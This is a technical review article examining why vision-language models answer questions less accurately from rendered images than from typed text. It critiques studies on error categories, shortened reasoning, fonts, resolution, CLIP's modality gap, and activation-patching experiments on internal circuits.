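The researchers also checked whether models that transcribe badly score badly. Across model-benchmark pairs, the correlation between the share of wrongly transcribed words and accuracy was only −0.24. This is weaker evidence than the two-pass result because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, which hides any effect of reading, and because counting wrong words gives a misread "the" the same weight as a misread "12".

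### Sorting 4,195 wrong answers

Sun and colleagues classified the models' mistakes using grounded theory, a method from qualitative social research in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. GPT-5.2 read 1,000 wrong answers and gave each a short label, either reusing an earlier one or creating a new one, which produced 415 labels. It then compared further errors with these labels, while a person approved or rejected every proposed change, until 50 errors in a row required nothing new. Finally, a researcher grouped the labels into seven categories.

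They then classified 4,195 errors from the text mode and the two plain image modes, taking up to 150 for each pair of model and benchmark. Factual or conceptual mistakes were the most common (30.4%), followed by incomplete answers (26.0%), calculation errors (16.2%), format errors (12.5%), reasoning errors (11.0%), misinterpreted questions (2.1%) and correct answers with a contradictory explanation (0.8%).

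Calculation errors rose from 11.1 percent of all errors in text mode to 16.7 percent in image mode, and format errors rose from 5.9 to 8.0 percent. The share of factual errors hardly changed, and reasoning errors increased only slightly. The first version of the paper presented this as evidence that images interfere with reading but not with knowledge or inference.

One problem with that inference is that the percentages are shares of errors, and the total number of errors changes with the mode. Suppose a model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong in text and 40 wrong in images, and factual mistakes make up 30 percent of the errors both times. The number of factual mistakes rises from 3 to 12 even though their share stays the same. Images could therefore make every kind of mistake more common without changing the shares.

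The second problem is that a "calculation error" need not involve a misread digit. The classification instructions define it as any error involving numbers or formulas, including bad arithmetic and the wrong choice of formula. Qwen3-VL-8B's answer of 12 miles per hour for Marissa would probably count as a calculation error, although the response does not show what the model read. The closest category to misreading is the misinterpreted question, which the instructions describe as rarely used.

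Agreement on the error categories was moderate. The researchers compared human labels with those of GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a sample of 50 errors, although the published percentages fit a sample of 44. Humans chose the same category as GPT-5.2 for 75.0 percent of errors and the same category as Claude for 81.8 percent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 for humans and GPT-5.2 and 0.69 for humans and Claude. All three agreed on 68.2 percent of errors. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers disagreed most about whether errors were factual or reasoning errors. Their claim that knowledge and reasoning are unaffected depends on that distinction.

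### From "reading" to reasoning

The response lengths suggest a different cause, shortened reasoning. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in text mode and 32 in image mode. An answer with its surrounding tags takes up about 20 characters, so in image mode the model usually wrote only the answer.

The first version of the paper mentioned this shortening as a second mechanism beside misreading, but concluded that images impair "reading, not thinking", which is still the claim in the title. The current version links the loss mainly to shortened reasoning rather than to failures of perception or knowledge. The GSM8K scores and the number of classified errors did not change, so the same results have supported two nearly opposite conclusions.

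For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K, the current version's explanation is much better. The model transcribed the images well but wrote almost no steps when solving the problems in them. It recovered nearly all of its accuracy after the researchers trained it to write out steps for images too. The researchers don't claim to have isolated the cause.

The explanation is harder to extend to the other models. Pixtral-12B's responses also shrank, from 115 characters to 23, but its accuracy rose from 3.8 to 8.1 percent. Its answers to typed questions were probably already too short to be of much use. Multiple-choice results are also hard to explain this way. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 7.4 points on MMLU, where many questions test recall and a model can answer without any working, but less than a point on ARC.

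Sun and colleagues' prompts told the models to put "only the final answer" between two tags and never asked for reasoning steps. A model could interpret this as an instruction to write nothing but the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B usually explained its answer anyway in text mode, but usually didn't in image mode.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 19.5 percent of the typed GSM8K problems with these prompts. When van Sprang and colleagues asked it to think step by step, it solved 84.4 percent of the typed problems in GSM-Symbolic, a closely related benchmark. The two studies also differ in their problems and in how they extract answers, but many of the scores in the GSM8K table probably measure whether a model wrote out its reasoning.

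### What happens when models are told to show their steps

Shortened reasoning does not seem to cause the whole answer gap. If it did, asking for step-by-step reasoning in both modes should close the gap, but when Van Sprang and colleagues asked for it in every mode of REST, all 15 models still answered inconsistently.

The extreme losses became rarer. On GSM-Symbolic, nine of the 15 models scored within about 3 points of their text accuracy with image input. Two of the nine were Qwen2.5-VL models that also appear in the GSM8K table. The largest losses were 28.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 22.0 for Phi-4. These are far smaller than Qwen3-VL-8B's 63-point loss, although that model was not in the test.

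A model asked for steps may still write fewer of them for a picture than for text, so shortened reasoning could explain some of the remaining losses. It is a less plausible explanation for the inconsistency of models whose average accuracy hardly changed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about the same on typed and pictured equations but got different ones right. If it generally wrote less for pictures, its score on them should have been lower.

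In *TokenSwap*, too, asking for steps didn't reliably shrink the gap, and neither did showing a few worked examples or combining the two. The prompts raised accuracy with text as well as with pictures. This is evidence against better prompts as a general fix, but it is weaker evidence about printed questions, because most of the loss in that benchmark comes from failing to recognize what a picture shows. A model that mistakes a drawing of an ace for a generic playing card will reason about the wrong thing, even if it reasons at length.

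Van Sprang and colleagues also told the models to transcribe each picture before solving it. This should help if a model has trouble using information that it has only in visual form, because the transcript gives it the same information as ordinary text. The results went in both directions, even among questions that the models had transcribed perfectly in a separate test:

| Model and task | Text (%) | Image (%) | Image, transcribing first (%) |
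|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, GSM-Symbolic | 79.4 | 50.5 | 59.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, equations | 87.2 | 75.2 | 85.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, MMLU | 89.3 | 87.8 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, MMLU | 84.4 | 77.0 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, equations | 48.0 | 48.7 | 36.7 |
| InternVL3-2B, equations | 14.0 | 33.3 | 9.3 |

When told to transcribe the image, Qwen2.5-VL-32B recovered most of its loss on the equations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite recovered about a third of its loss on the word problems. Others got worse. The researchers conclude that misreading doesn't drive the inconsistency, which seems right for these easily legible pictures. But transcribing gives the model a second task and uses up part of its limited response length, so a decline doesn't show that the transcript was useless.

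### The dispute over fonts

The remaining possible explanation is that the images differ from those the models were trained on. Sun and colleagues rendered the same questions in four styles: black on white in an ordinary font, white on black, a typewriter-like font, and Priestacy, a font that imitates handwriting. The first three produced similar scores. The handwriting font caused the largest drop in every model, and changing the font alone shifted accuracy by up to 47 points. They conclude that part of the answer gap comes from training, because text in a handwriting font is rare in the images that models learn from.

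Van Sprang and colleagues found that font had little effect on accuracy. They used DejaVu Sans, Courier New and Cursive in REST+, the version of their test with varied pictures. Most models' accuracy differed by less than 2 percentage points between fonts, and the largest difference was 5.3 points, for Phi-3.5.

Sun and colleagues note that their result contradicts REST, which they describe as finding that font doesn't affect consistency. The difference between measuring accuracy and measuring consistency can't explain the disagreement, because the 2-point figure in REST+ is a difference in accuracy.

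The filter in REST is a more likely explanation, because most of its analyses leave out questions that the model transcribed incorrectly. If a handwriting font made 40 out of 100 questions unreadable to a model and had no effect on the other 60, the model's accuracy would fall steeply without the filter. The filter would remove those 40 questions, and the font would appear harmless. Both studies could then be correct, and the font would lower accuracy by causing the model to misread questions.

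The fonts may also differ in difficulty. "Cursive" and Priestacy both imitate handwriting, but some script fonts are much easier to read than others. Van Sprang and colleagues checked by eye that each of their fonts was legible even at the lowest resolution. They also used only MMLU questions, where guessing limits how far a score can fall. The 47 points are the most extreme result from many combinations of model and benchmark, so they would differ from a typical value in another study even if the fonts had the same effect in both.

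The experiment can't separate the effect of an unfamiliar font from that of an illegible one, because Priestacy may be both. The easiest way to separate them would be to apply the transcription filter to the Priestacy pictures. If the drop vanished, the models had misread the pictures. If a large drop remained, the font would be interfering with something after reading.

### Resolution, color and visual tokens

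Low resolution causes some models to misread text but barely affects others. Van Sprang and colleagues rendered MMLU questions as images at 50, 100 and 200 dots per inch. They measured how often a model transcribed the whole question correctly and how often it gave the same answer to the image as to the text.

| Model | Correct transcripts, 50 dpi (%) | Correct transcripts, 200 dpi (%) | Matching answers, 50 dpi (%) | Matching answers, 200 dpi (%) |
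|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57.4 | 94.3 | 53.6 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89.6 | 97.1 | 71.5 | 83.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.9 | 88.6 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 95.1 | 96.3 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

Misreading is clearly part of the problem for Claude Haiku 4.5. Its transcription accuracy and consistency fell together, and across all versions of the pictures its consistency was 65.7 percent on correctly transcribed questions but 45.8 percent on the full set. InternVL3-14B transcribed equally well at both resolutions, but its answers matched slightly less often at the lower one, so resolution seems to have a small effect apart from misreading.

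Sun and colleagues shrank images of ARC questions and programming tasks to three quarters, half and a quarter of their original dimensions. Most models' scores held steady down to half size and dropped sharply at a quarter. InternVL3.5-8B, the only tested model with a component that adjusts how finely it processes each image, did as well at a quarter of the size as at full size.

More pixels per letter didn't always help. When the researchers set the text in small 10-point type on a full-size canvas, filling only 5 to 11 percent of the area, every model did better than with the larger lettering. This could be because 10-point type is common in documents, but the experiment didn't test that.

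Most models in REST+ scored higher with red or yellow letters than with black ones, which is odd because yellow on white is hard for people to read. DeepSeek-VL2-Small and Qwen2.5-VL-32B improved by more than 5 percent relative to their scores with black text. However, each question appeared in only one of six colors, so red and yellow each covered about 180 questions. For a model that scores around 80 percent, a relative improvement of 5 percent on 180 questions is about seven more correct answers. Picking out the two best colors after seeing the results also makes chance differences look larger. I would be surprised if yellow's advantage held up in a larger test.

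A picture with more pixels usually produces more visual tokens, so resolution effects might really be effects of token count. The evidence for this is thin. Qwen2.5-VL-32B used an average of 104 visual tokens at 50 dots per inch, compared with 142 tokens for the typed question, and its accuracy was 1.8 percent higher with the picture. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did noticeably worse with pictures than with text at a similar token count. InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens at every resolution, ten times as many as for text, which may be why its transcripts didn't deteriorate. Having many visual tokens may help a model read small print, but the Qwen2.5-VL-32B result shows that having few doesn't necessarily lower accuracy.

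### Why research papers appeared to work better as images

If models do badly on rendered text because it looks unlike their training images, they should do better on pages from real documents. Sun and colleagues tested this with QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. They gave models the full text of each paper in text mode and images of its original pages in image mode. GPT-5 graded each answer as correct, partly correct or wrong.

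All five models in the main comparison did better with the page images. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9 to 77.3 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B more than doubled its score, from 30.5 to 64.4. The researchers think page images suit models whose training included many documents.

One alternative is that the typed text lacked something that the pages contained. The researchers write that they removed all questions that depend on tables or figures, to keep the comparison fair. But the scores in their main results are identical to scores they label in the appendix as coming from "figure/table-dependent questions". If that label is correct, the typed text lacked the figures and tables needed to answer the questions.

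It appears to be correct. In text mode, GPT-5.2, InternVL3-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B all scored 3 to 5 points higher on the full set of questions than on this subset. If the subset had excluded the questions about figures, the models would have to have done better on those questions than on the rest without seeing any figures, which is unlikely.

The reversal also appears in the full set, which includes images rendered from each paper's plain text as a control.

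| Model | Typed text (%) | Original pages (%) | Plain text as images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (labeled GPT-5 in the appendix) | 55.4 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.2 | 75.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48.1 | 55.3 | 63.0 |

Rendering the plain text as images produced nearly all of the improvement, and for InternVL3-8B it worked better than the original pages. These renderings still lack the figures and original layout, and they keep any errors from the text extraction, so these problems can explain at most a small part of the reversal on the full set. The realism of the pages can also explain at most a small part, since it added less than 1 point for the three models that benefited from it.

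The typed scores therefore look suspiciously low. The models may handle a very long typed paper badly, or they may phrase their answers differently depending on the mode. A second measure in the appendix, which scores an answer by the words it shares with the reference answer, supports the latter possibility. By this measure, GPT-5.2 did about equally well with typed text and original pages (29.2 and 28.3), while InternVL3-8B did better with text (21.6 and 12.5). This measure is crude because it penalizes correct answers that use different words. Still, the 20-point advantage appears only in the automated grader's scores, so the answers need checking by hand before the advantage is used to support a theory.

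In SQuAD, the other test with real documents, models answered 100 questions about Wikipedia articles, with the passage either typed or in a screenshot. Five of six models did worse with the screenshot, which is the usual pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 95.0 to 85.5 percent and InternVL3.5-8B from 98.0 to 86.0, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 3.5 points. The largest reported loss, GPT-5.2's fall from 97.5 to 71.7 percent, may be a copying error, because the appendix lists the same number, 71.69, as the model's word-overlap score.

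Even here, the text and image inputs didn't always contain the same words. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, about the names of an eighteenth-century war, the screenshot and the typed passage are differently worded versions of the same article.

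## Where text and image representations lie inside the model

Qwen2.5-VL-7B may have solved different equations in text and in images because a typed equation and a picture of it produce different vectors inside the model. The same calculation would then start from different numbers and sometimes end in a different answer. Neither misreading nor shortened reasoning easily explains the difference. How plausible this explanation is depends on how far apart text and image vectors lie and whether that distance affects the model's output. Researchers first studied this in CLIP, which is simpler than a model that writes answers.

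### How CLIP learns to match images with captions

OpenAI trained CLIP from scratch on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Each training step uses a batch of *N* pairs. The image encoder turns image *i* into a vector *x_i*, and the text encoder turns its caption into a vector *y_i*. The software scales all vectors to length 1, so their dot products equal their cosine similarities. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the loss for picking the right caption for each image as:

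−(1/*N*) Σ_i log [ exp(*x_i* · *y_i* / *τ*) / Σ_j exp(*x_i* · *y_j* / *τ*) ]

The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the correct caption among the *N* captions in the batch. The loss is small when this probability is close to 1. A second loss does the same for the correct image for each caption, and training reduces the average of the two. The temperature *τ* controls how strongly differences in cosine affect these probabilities. CLIP learned a value of 1/100, so if the correct caption's cosine is 0.05 higher than a wrong caption's, CLIP gives the correct one e⁵, or about 148, times the probability.

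This loss depends only on the differences between cosines, so a matching pair can have a low cosine as long as the mismatched pairs have lower ones.

To measure the gap, Liang and colleagues subtracted the average caption vector from the average image vector for 5,000 captioned photographs. The difference had a length of 0.82. The maximum is 2, which would require all image vectors to share one point on a sphere and all caption vectors to share the opposite point.

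### A wide gap with perfect matching

Suppose two images have the vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and their captions have (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). The first two coordinates represent the content, and the third is 1 for images and −1 for captions. All four vectors have length √2, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 2.

| | Caption 1 | Caption 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
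| Image 2 | −0.5 | 0 |

The average image vector is (0.5, 0.5, 1) and the average caption vector is (0.5, 0.5, −1). They are 2 units apart, or about 1.41 after scaling each image and caption vector to length 1, which is much wider than CLIP's gap. The two images have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, so each resembles the other image more than its own caption. Still, each image has a higher cosine with its own caption than with the other caption, and each caption is likewise closer to its own image. Deleting the third coordinate would close the gap and raise the matching cosines to 1 and the mismatched ones to 0, but the matches would stay the same.

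The gap between text and image representations need not change an answer by itself, though it can change how certain the choice is. At a temperature of 1, the correct caption gets a probability of 62 percent with the gap and 73 percent without it. At CLIP's temperature, both probabilities are nearly 100 percent, so closing the gap would bring almost no benefit in training.

### Narrow cones at the start of training

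Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of the encoders before training. They ran 5,000 inputs through each of three trained networks and found that the average cosine between two outputs of the same network was between 0.47 and 0.56. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine near 0, so each network's outputs filled only a narrow cone. In an image network with random weights, the average cosine was 0.99, and a cone appeared even when the inputs were random noise.

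The nonlinear steps inside each layer seem to cause this effect, because networks without them showed little of it. The direction of the cone depends on the random starting weights. When the researchers initialized a network 25 times and fed it the same data, they got 25 distinct cones. CLIP's two encoders also start with different weights, so their outputs lie in separate cones before training. This would happen even if both encoders processed images.

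Training then keeps the two groups apart. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text vectors toward each other, the loss rose from its minimum at the original distance of 0.82. This increase gradually disappeared as they raised the temperature. In a simulation with six image-caption pairs, the loss increased only if two of the images each lay closer to the other's caption than to their own.

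Another of their experiments weakens the case that the starting point causes the gap. They trained one model from an ordinary start, and its gap went from 1.19 to 1.30. They trained another after transforming its text vectors to lie close to the image vectors, and its gap went from 0.04 to 0.75. The starting point affected the final gap, but training also produced a large gap from almost nothing.

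### Captions that leave things out

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the gap between image and text vectors mainly to the training data. A photograph of a dog on a beach also shows the weather, the waves and the dog's collar, while its caption may read only "a dog on a beach". The image encoder processes the photograph without the caption, so it can't select only the details the caption mentions, and this limits how similar the two vectors can become. Once matching pairs can't get any closer, training can reduce the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Because the loss compares images only with captions, this pushes the image vectors as a group away from the caption vectors.

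To test this, the researchers created pictures of handwritten digits that varied in features such as thickness, size and color. They left the pictures unchanged and varied how many of these features the captions named. The more features the captions named, the smaller the gap became. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap, which should not happen if training preserves the starting cones. They also trained three CLIP models on web images with full, half and quarter captions, and fuller captions again produced a smaller gap.

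These two accounts may overlap. A caption like "1-blue" fits many of the digit pictures equally well, so short captions create the kind of confusable pairs that produced resistance in Liang and colleagues' simulation.

Schrodi and colleagues also propose a function for the gap. When captions are sparse, a well-trained model should be less certain which caption belongs to an image. Widening the gap lowers its certainty, as in the drop from 73 to 62 percent above, and so does raising the temperature. They took a model trained on full captions and trained it further on quarter captions, once with an adjustable temperature and once with a fixed one. The gap grew more when the temperature was fixed, as they had predicted.

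Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in an idealized simulation without the causes earlier studies had suspected. The paper attributes the gap to contrastive training itself, which is hard to reconcile with Schrodi and colleagues' finding that such training can close the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training, and notes that most of these studies tested their explanations on small numbers of examples.

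Across 98 models like CLIP, Schrodi and colleagues found that a wider gap between text and image representations went with slightly better performance. However, larger models and models trained on more data also performed better, and when the researchers controlled for such factors, a wider gap went with worse performance.

Changing the gap between a trained model's image and text vectors has had mixed effects on accuracy. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy on a land-use dataset from 54.1 to 56.5 percent by narrowing the gap, and on a set of everyday objects from 90.1 to 90.8 percent by widening it. They report the best shift for each task, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. Schrodi and colleagues found that two coordinates were enough to tell all images from all captions. When they removed the coordinates that differed most between images and captions, the gap narrowed, but accuracy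 fell sharply and only partly recovered as they removed more.

### Why CLIP is a poor guide to models that write answers

CLIP compares two final vectors, whereas a model that writes answers passes its visual tokens through all the layers of a language model. The third coordinate in the example could matter a great deal in such a model, because a layer trained on inputs with −1 there may respond differently to a 1. The layer could also learn to ignore the coordinate. We can't determine which happens from experiments on CLIP.

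The theories about CLIP's gap also don't transfer easily to models that write answers. These models mostly learn by predicting the next token, which doesn't push mismatched images and captions apart. Cones could still form, since they appeared in several kinds of untrained networks. Sparse captions are a less likely cause when the image shows a typed question, because the text and image versions contain the same words. They could still contribute indirectly if the vision encoder learned from them to discard small details like print.

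### Whether the vectors converge across the layers

Shukor and Cord (2024), in *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, studied language models trained only on text. They left the language model unchanged and trained only the connector that feeds it visual tokens. After each layer, they averaged the visual tokens of a picture and the word tokens of its caption, then computed the cosine similarity between the two averages. The similarity stayed low, at about 0.1 for models trained on a single task each and about 0.15 for a version of the open vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 trained on several tasks. Text and images occupied separate cones, as in CLIP, although no contrastive loss had been used to connect the language model to the images.

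A different measure did increase with depth. For each picture and caption, Shukor and Cord took the highest cosine similarity between any visual token and any word token, which rose through the middle layers and was highest in the deep ones. A single patch that resembles a single word is enough to raise this maximum, so most of the picture may still be far from the text.

They also examined what each layer adds to the vectors. The attention step's outputs for text and images were much more similar, with cosines of 0.45 and 0.58 in the same two kinds of model. The layers therefore make fairly similar additions to both, but these are small compared with the original difference, so the totals remain apart. The model processes text and images more similarly than one would guess from the cosine of 0.1 between their averages.

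Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, avoid this difficulty by testing whether matching inputs are more similar than unrelated ones. In the example with four vectors, they are, because matching inputs have a cosine of 0 and mismatched pairs have a cosine of −0.5. The cosine of 0 alone would suggest no relationship. Wu and colleagues argue that models bring different languages, notations and kinds of input into a shared space where similar meanings lie close together.

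Their measurements on typed text show where in the model this happens. They compared the model's representations of 5,260 English sentences with those of their Chinese translations and of unrelated Chinese sentences. The English sentences were more similar to their translations, and the gap was largest in the middle layers. For sums written in digits and in words, such as "5+3" and "five plus three", the gap was largest in the early and middle layers and then shrank almost to zero. A likely reason is that the last layers prepare the next token, which has to be in the right language or notation.

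Wu and colleagues report that the model also represents images in the shared space. Like Shukor and Cord, they find that text and image vectors become more similar after the first layers. The similarity does not necessarily keep increasing until the last layer, and the layer where it peaks probably depends on the model, the inputs and the similarity measure.

Shukor and Cord also found that models with more similar text and image vectors scored higher on several benchmarks and described fewer objects that were not in the picture. They conclude that poor alignment between the vectors is the main cause of these errors, but their evidence does not establish this. Part of it comes from successive snapshots of one model during training. Training makes the vectors more similar and improves the model's performance, so similarity and performance would rise together even if neither affected the other.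 Their comparison of LLaVA-1.5 variants avoids this problem, but the variants also differ in other ways, and the study covers only frozen language models with up to 7 billion parameters.

### Photographs, written labels and words in REST

Van Sprang and colleagues applied a related measure to models whose consistency they had already tested. They presented 1,000 examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, in three versions each. A goldfish, for example, could appear as a photograph, an image of the word "goldfish" or the typed word. They designed the prompts to get the same response to all three.

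The researchers recorded each model's vectors at every layer and averaged them over the tokens of the image or the word. For each photograph, they checked which of the 1,000 typed labels had the vector with the highest cosine similarity to the photograph's vector. The score is the share of photographs whose label came first, so random choices would score about 0.1 percent. They did the same for the images of written labels and repeated both tests in the opposite direction, matching each typed label to an image. They used each model's score at its best layer.

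Models that scored higher on this test tended to give consistent answers in REST. Written labels matched the typed words better than photographs did, as one would expect, since a photograph of a goldfish also shows the water and the tank.

Van Sprang and colleagues suggest that the answer gap may arise because models reason inconsistently when their text and image vectors lie in distinct regions. This would fit the puzzling result with the equations, because slightly different vectors could change the outcome of borderline calculations in either direction, so the model would gain some correct answers and lose others.

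### Closer vectors or better models?

Their test, however, measures whether a model places each image nearest to its own word, not whether text and images lie in distinct regions. In the earlier example, the two images are far from the two captions but would still score 100 percent, because each image is closer to its own caption than to the other one. A low score can also occur with or without a wide gap. The correlation therefore supports the narrower claim that consistent models preserve the matches between individual images and words. Cho and Park's experiment with sound and images also counts against the average distance as an explanation.

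Matching the word "goldfish" is also much simpler than representing an equation. The equations 2A + B = 15 and A + 2B = 15 contain the same symbols, and averaging over all tokens can blur the difference between them. A model could therefore score well on object labels and still represent the relations in a pictured equation poorly. Using the best layer is another limitation, because the layer where labels match best may not be the one that determines the answer.

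The comparison includes only open models because outsiders cannot access the internal vectors of GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two most consistent models in REST. The main test had 11 models, and 10 of them form five pairs, each from one family, such as Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B. Models in a family tend to share training data and design, so the 11 results provide less evidence than 11 independent results would.

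General ability could also produce the correlation. A model with a better vision encoder and more training will probably match more labels and answer more questions correctly, and high accuracy limits how inconsistent a model can be. If a model answers 95 percent of the questions correctly in each of REST's three forms, at most 15 percent of the questions can have a wrong answer in at least one form, so it must give the same answer in all three on at least 85 percent. At 50 percent accuracy, there is no such minimum. Van Sprang and colleagues found that consistency in REST also rises with scores on MMMU, a broad test of questions about images. Among the 98 CLIP-like models, controlling for size and similar factors was enough to reverse the relationship between gap and performance.

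Comparing models of similar ability would be fairer. Gemma-3-4B solved 82.2 percent of the typed problems in GSM-Symbolic and Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 84.4 percent, but Gemma gave the same answer in all three forms on 55.4 percent of the problems, compared with 73.8 percent for Qwen. Their skill at typed arithmetic can't explain such a large difference in consistency. If the more consistent model in pairs like this also matched images and words better, general ability would be a less convincing explanation.

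An even better test would use a single model and check whether it gives the same answer to the typed and pictured versions of a question more often when their vectors are similar. This would hold the model's overall ability constant, although researchers would still need to account for how hard each question is. They could also measure the distance between the vectors for two typed wordings of a question. If rewording moves the vectors as far as a picture does but changes fewer answers, the size of the shift can't explain why pictures change more answers.

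Van Sprang and colleagues leave open whether mismatched vectors cause inconsistent answers. They suggest training a model to make its text and image vectors more similar and checking whether its answers become more consistent. The extra training might also make the model better at understanding images, so the experiment would need a second model that trains equally long on the same images but isn't trained to make its vectors more similar. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the vectors in a finished model while it answers a question, because its weights stay the same.

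## Experiments that alter the model's internal processing

Suppose a researcher runs a model twice on the same question and replaces one internal vector in the second run. If the answer changes, the replacement must have caused it, because nothing else differed. A correlation, by contrast, could be due to a third factor. Researchers call this method activation patching when the replacement vector comes from another run, such as one on a different picture.

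Patching experiments show only the effect of the inserted vector. A patch can correct an answer without revealing why the model got it wrong, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

### Finding the components that matter

Nikankin and colleagues wrote five tasks, each in a text version and an image version:

- Counting: how many objects of one kind appear in a list or a picture.
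- Arithmetic: a calculation such as 56 + 14, typed or printed on a white background.
- Ordering: the color of, say, the third object from the left, in a described or pictured row of four.
- Factual recall: an athlete's sport, a musician's instrument or a landmark's country, given the name or a photograph.
- Sentiment: whether a described or pictured scene is happy, sad or neutral.

Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B scored higher on text than on images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Only the arithmetic task uses rendered text. In that task, Qwen2-VL-7B solved 99.2 percent of the calculations given as text and 67.6 percent of those rendered as images. Every task required a one-word answer, so shortened reasoning cannot explain the lower scores on images.

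The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each task, a small set of the model's components that is enough to perform it. A component could be an attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) or a single neuron in the MLP, the step that transforms each vector on its own. They counted the same head or neuron at different positions in the sequence as separate components.

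To find the important components, the researchers paired each question with another that has a different answer. Replacing one component's output with its output on the other question shows how much the right answer depends on that component. A model has too many components to test each one this way, so they used attribution patching, which estimates the effect. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, the rate at which the answer's score responds to small changes in that output. This method estimates the effects of all components at once, but the estimates can be wrong when a large change in output doesn't produce a proportional change in the score.

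They checked the resulting circuits with real replacements. Let *D* be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the other question's answer. Faithfulness is then:

(*D* with only the circuit intact − *D* with nothing intact) / (*D* in a normal run − *D* with nothing intact)

"Intact" components process the question normally, while all others are given the outputs they produced for the other question. If *D* is 6 in a normal run, −4 with nothing intact and 4.5 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 85 percent. For each task, the researchers chose the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 80 percent. They used three quarters of the questions to find components and the rest to measure faithfulness. On average, text circuits contained 7 percent of the components and image circuits 15 percent.

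The text and image circuits for the same task overlapped by only 18 percent on average, on a scale where 0 is the overlap of random circuits of the same sizes and 100 means identical circuits. Overlap was near zero at the positions of the data (the list or picture), 12 percent at the words of the question and 38 percent at the last position, where the answer begins. The 12 percent is surprising because the question's words were nearly the same in both versions. Some of the low overlap may reflect the larger size of the image circuits, because the measure divides the number of shared components by the number found in at least one of the two circuits. A circuit that lay entirely inside one twice its size would score no more than 50 percent.

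### Swapping parts of the circuits

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether different components can do the same job by exchanging parts of the two circuits and measuring faithfulness again. On a typed task, for instance, they kept the text circuit's components for the data and the answer but used the image circuit's components at the question's words. The swap changed which components stayed intact but moved no vectors between the text and image versions.

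Swapping the components for the question or the answer hardly lowered faithfulness, but swapping those for the data lowered it to the level of randomly chosen components. The data swap had to be cruder because no word corresponds to one particular patch of a picture, so the researchers kept the swapped components intact at every data position. The swap failed even though this should, if anything, have made it easier.

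This suggests that the two modes differ mainly in how the model processes the list or picture, before it uses the result to answer.

### Moving later vectors into earlier layers

The words of the question come after the picture in the sequence, and information can pass to them from the visual tokens at every layer. If most of this transfer happens in the first half of the model, a visual token that becomes similar to the word "banana" only near the end changes too late to help. Nikankin and colleagues found that visual tokens became more similar to the matching text in later layers, although in Gemma the similarity was high through most of the model.

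They used a method called back-patching to test whether the timing mattered. They ran the model on the image version of a question and recorded the vectors of all visual tokens at a later layer (e.g. layer 28). Then they ran it again, inserted those vectors at an earlier layer (e.g. layer 10), and let the model continue. The model could then use the later representation of the image earlier in its processing of the question's words. In some runs, they replaced the vectors at three or five neighboring layers at once.

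Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32 percent of the gap to text. The improvement was very uneven, as these results for three of the tasks show:

| Model and task | Text (%) | Image (%) | Gain on images (points) | Share of gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, sentiment | 98.7 | 92.6 | 5.5 | 90 |
| Pixtral-12B, sentiment | 98.3 | 69.7 | 17.8 | 62 |
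| Qwen2-VL-7B, sentiment | 97.4 | 92.6 | 2.1 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-12B, factual recall | 80.7 | 66.5 | 1.8 | 13 |
| Pixtral-12B, factual recall | 83.4 | 45.0 | 2.4 | 6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, factual recall | 73.5 | 68.1 | 0.3 | 6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, ordering | 76.1 | 46.0 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, ordering | 86.8 | 74.2 | 0.6 | 5 |

Pixtral also gained 4.0 points on ordering, where it had already done better with images than with text, so back-patching can evidently help even when a model does no worse with images.

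The reported gains are probably too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. They describe a held-out set of questions for the circuits, but not for choosing the layers. In a 40-layer model, the search they describe covers about 1,200 settings, and the best of so many would beat the normal score partly by chance. The search may have been wider than they describe. They write that they copied from the upper half of the layers into the lower half, but the best settings for Qwen2-VL-7B include one that copies from layer 11 and another that copies into layer 15.

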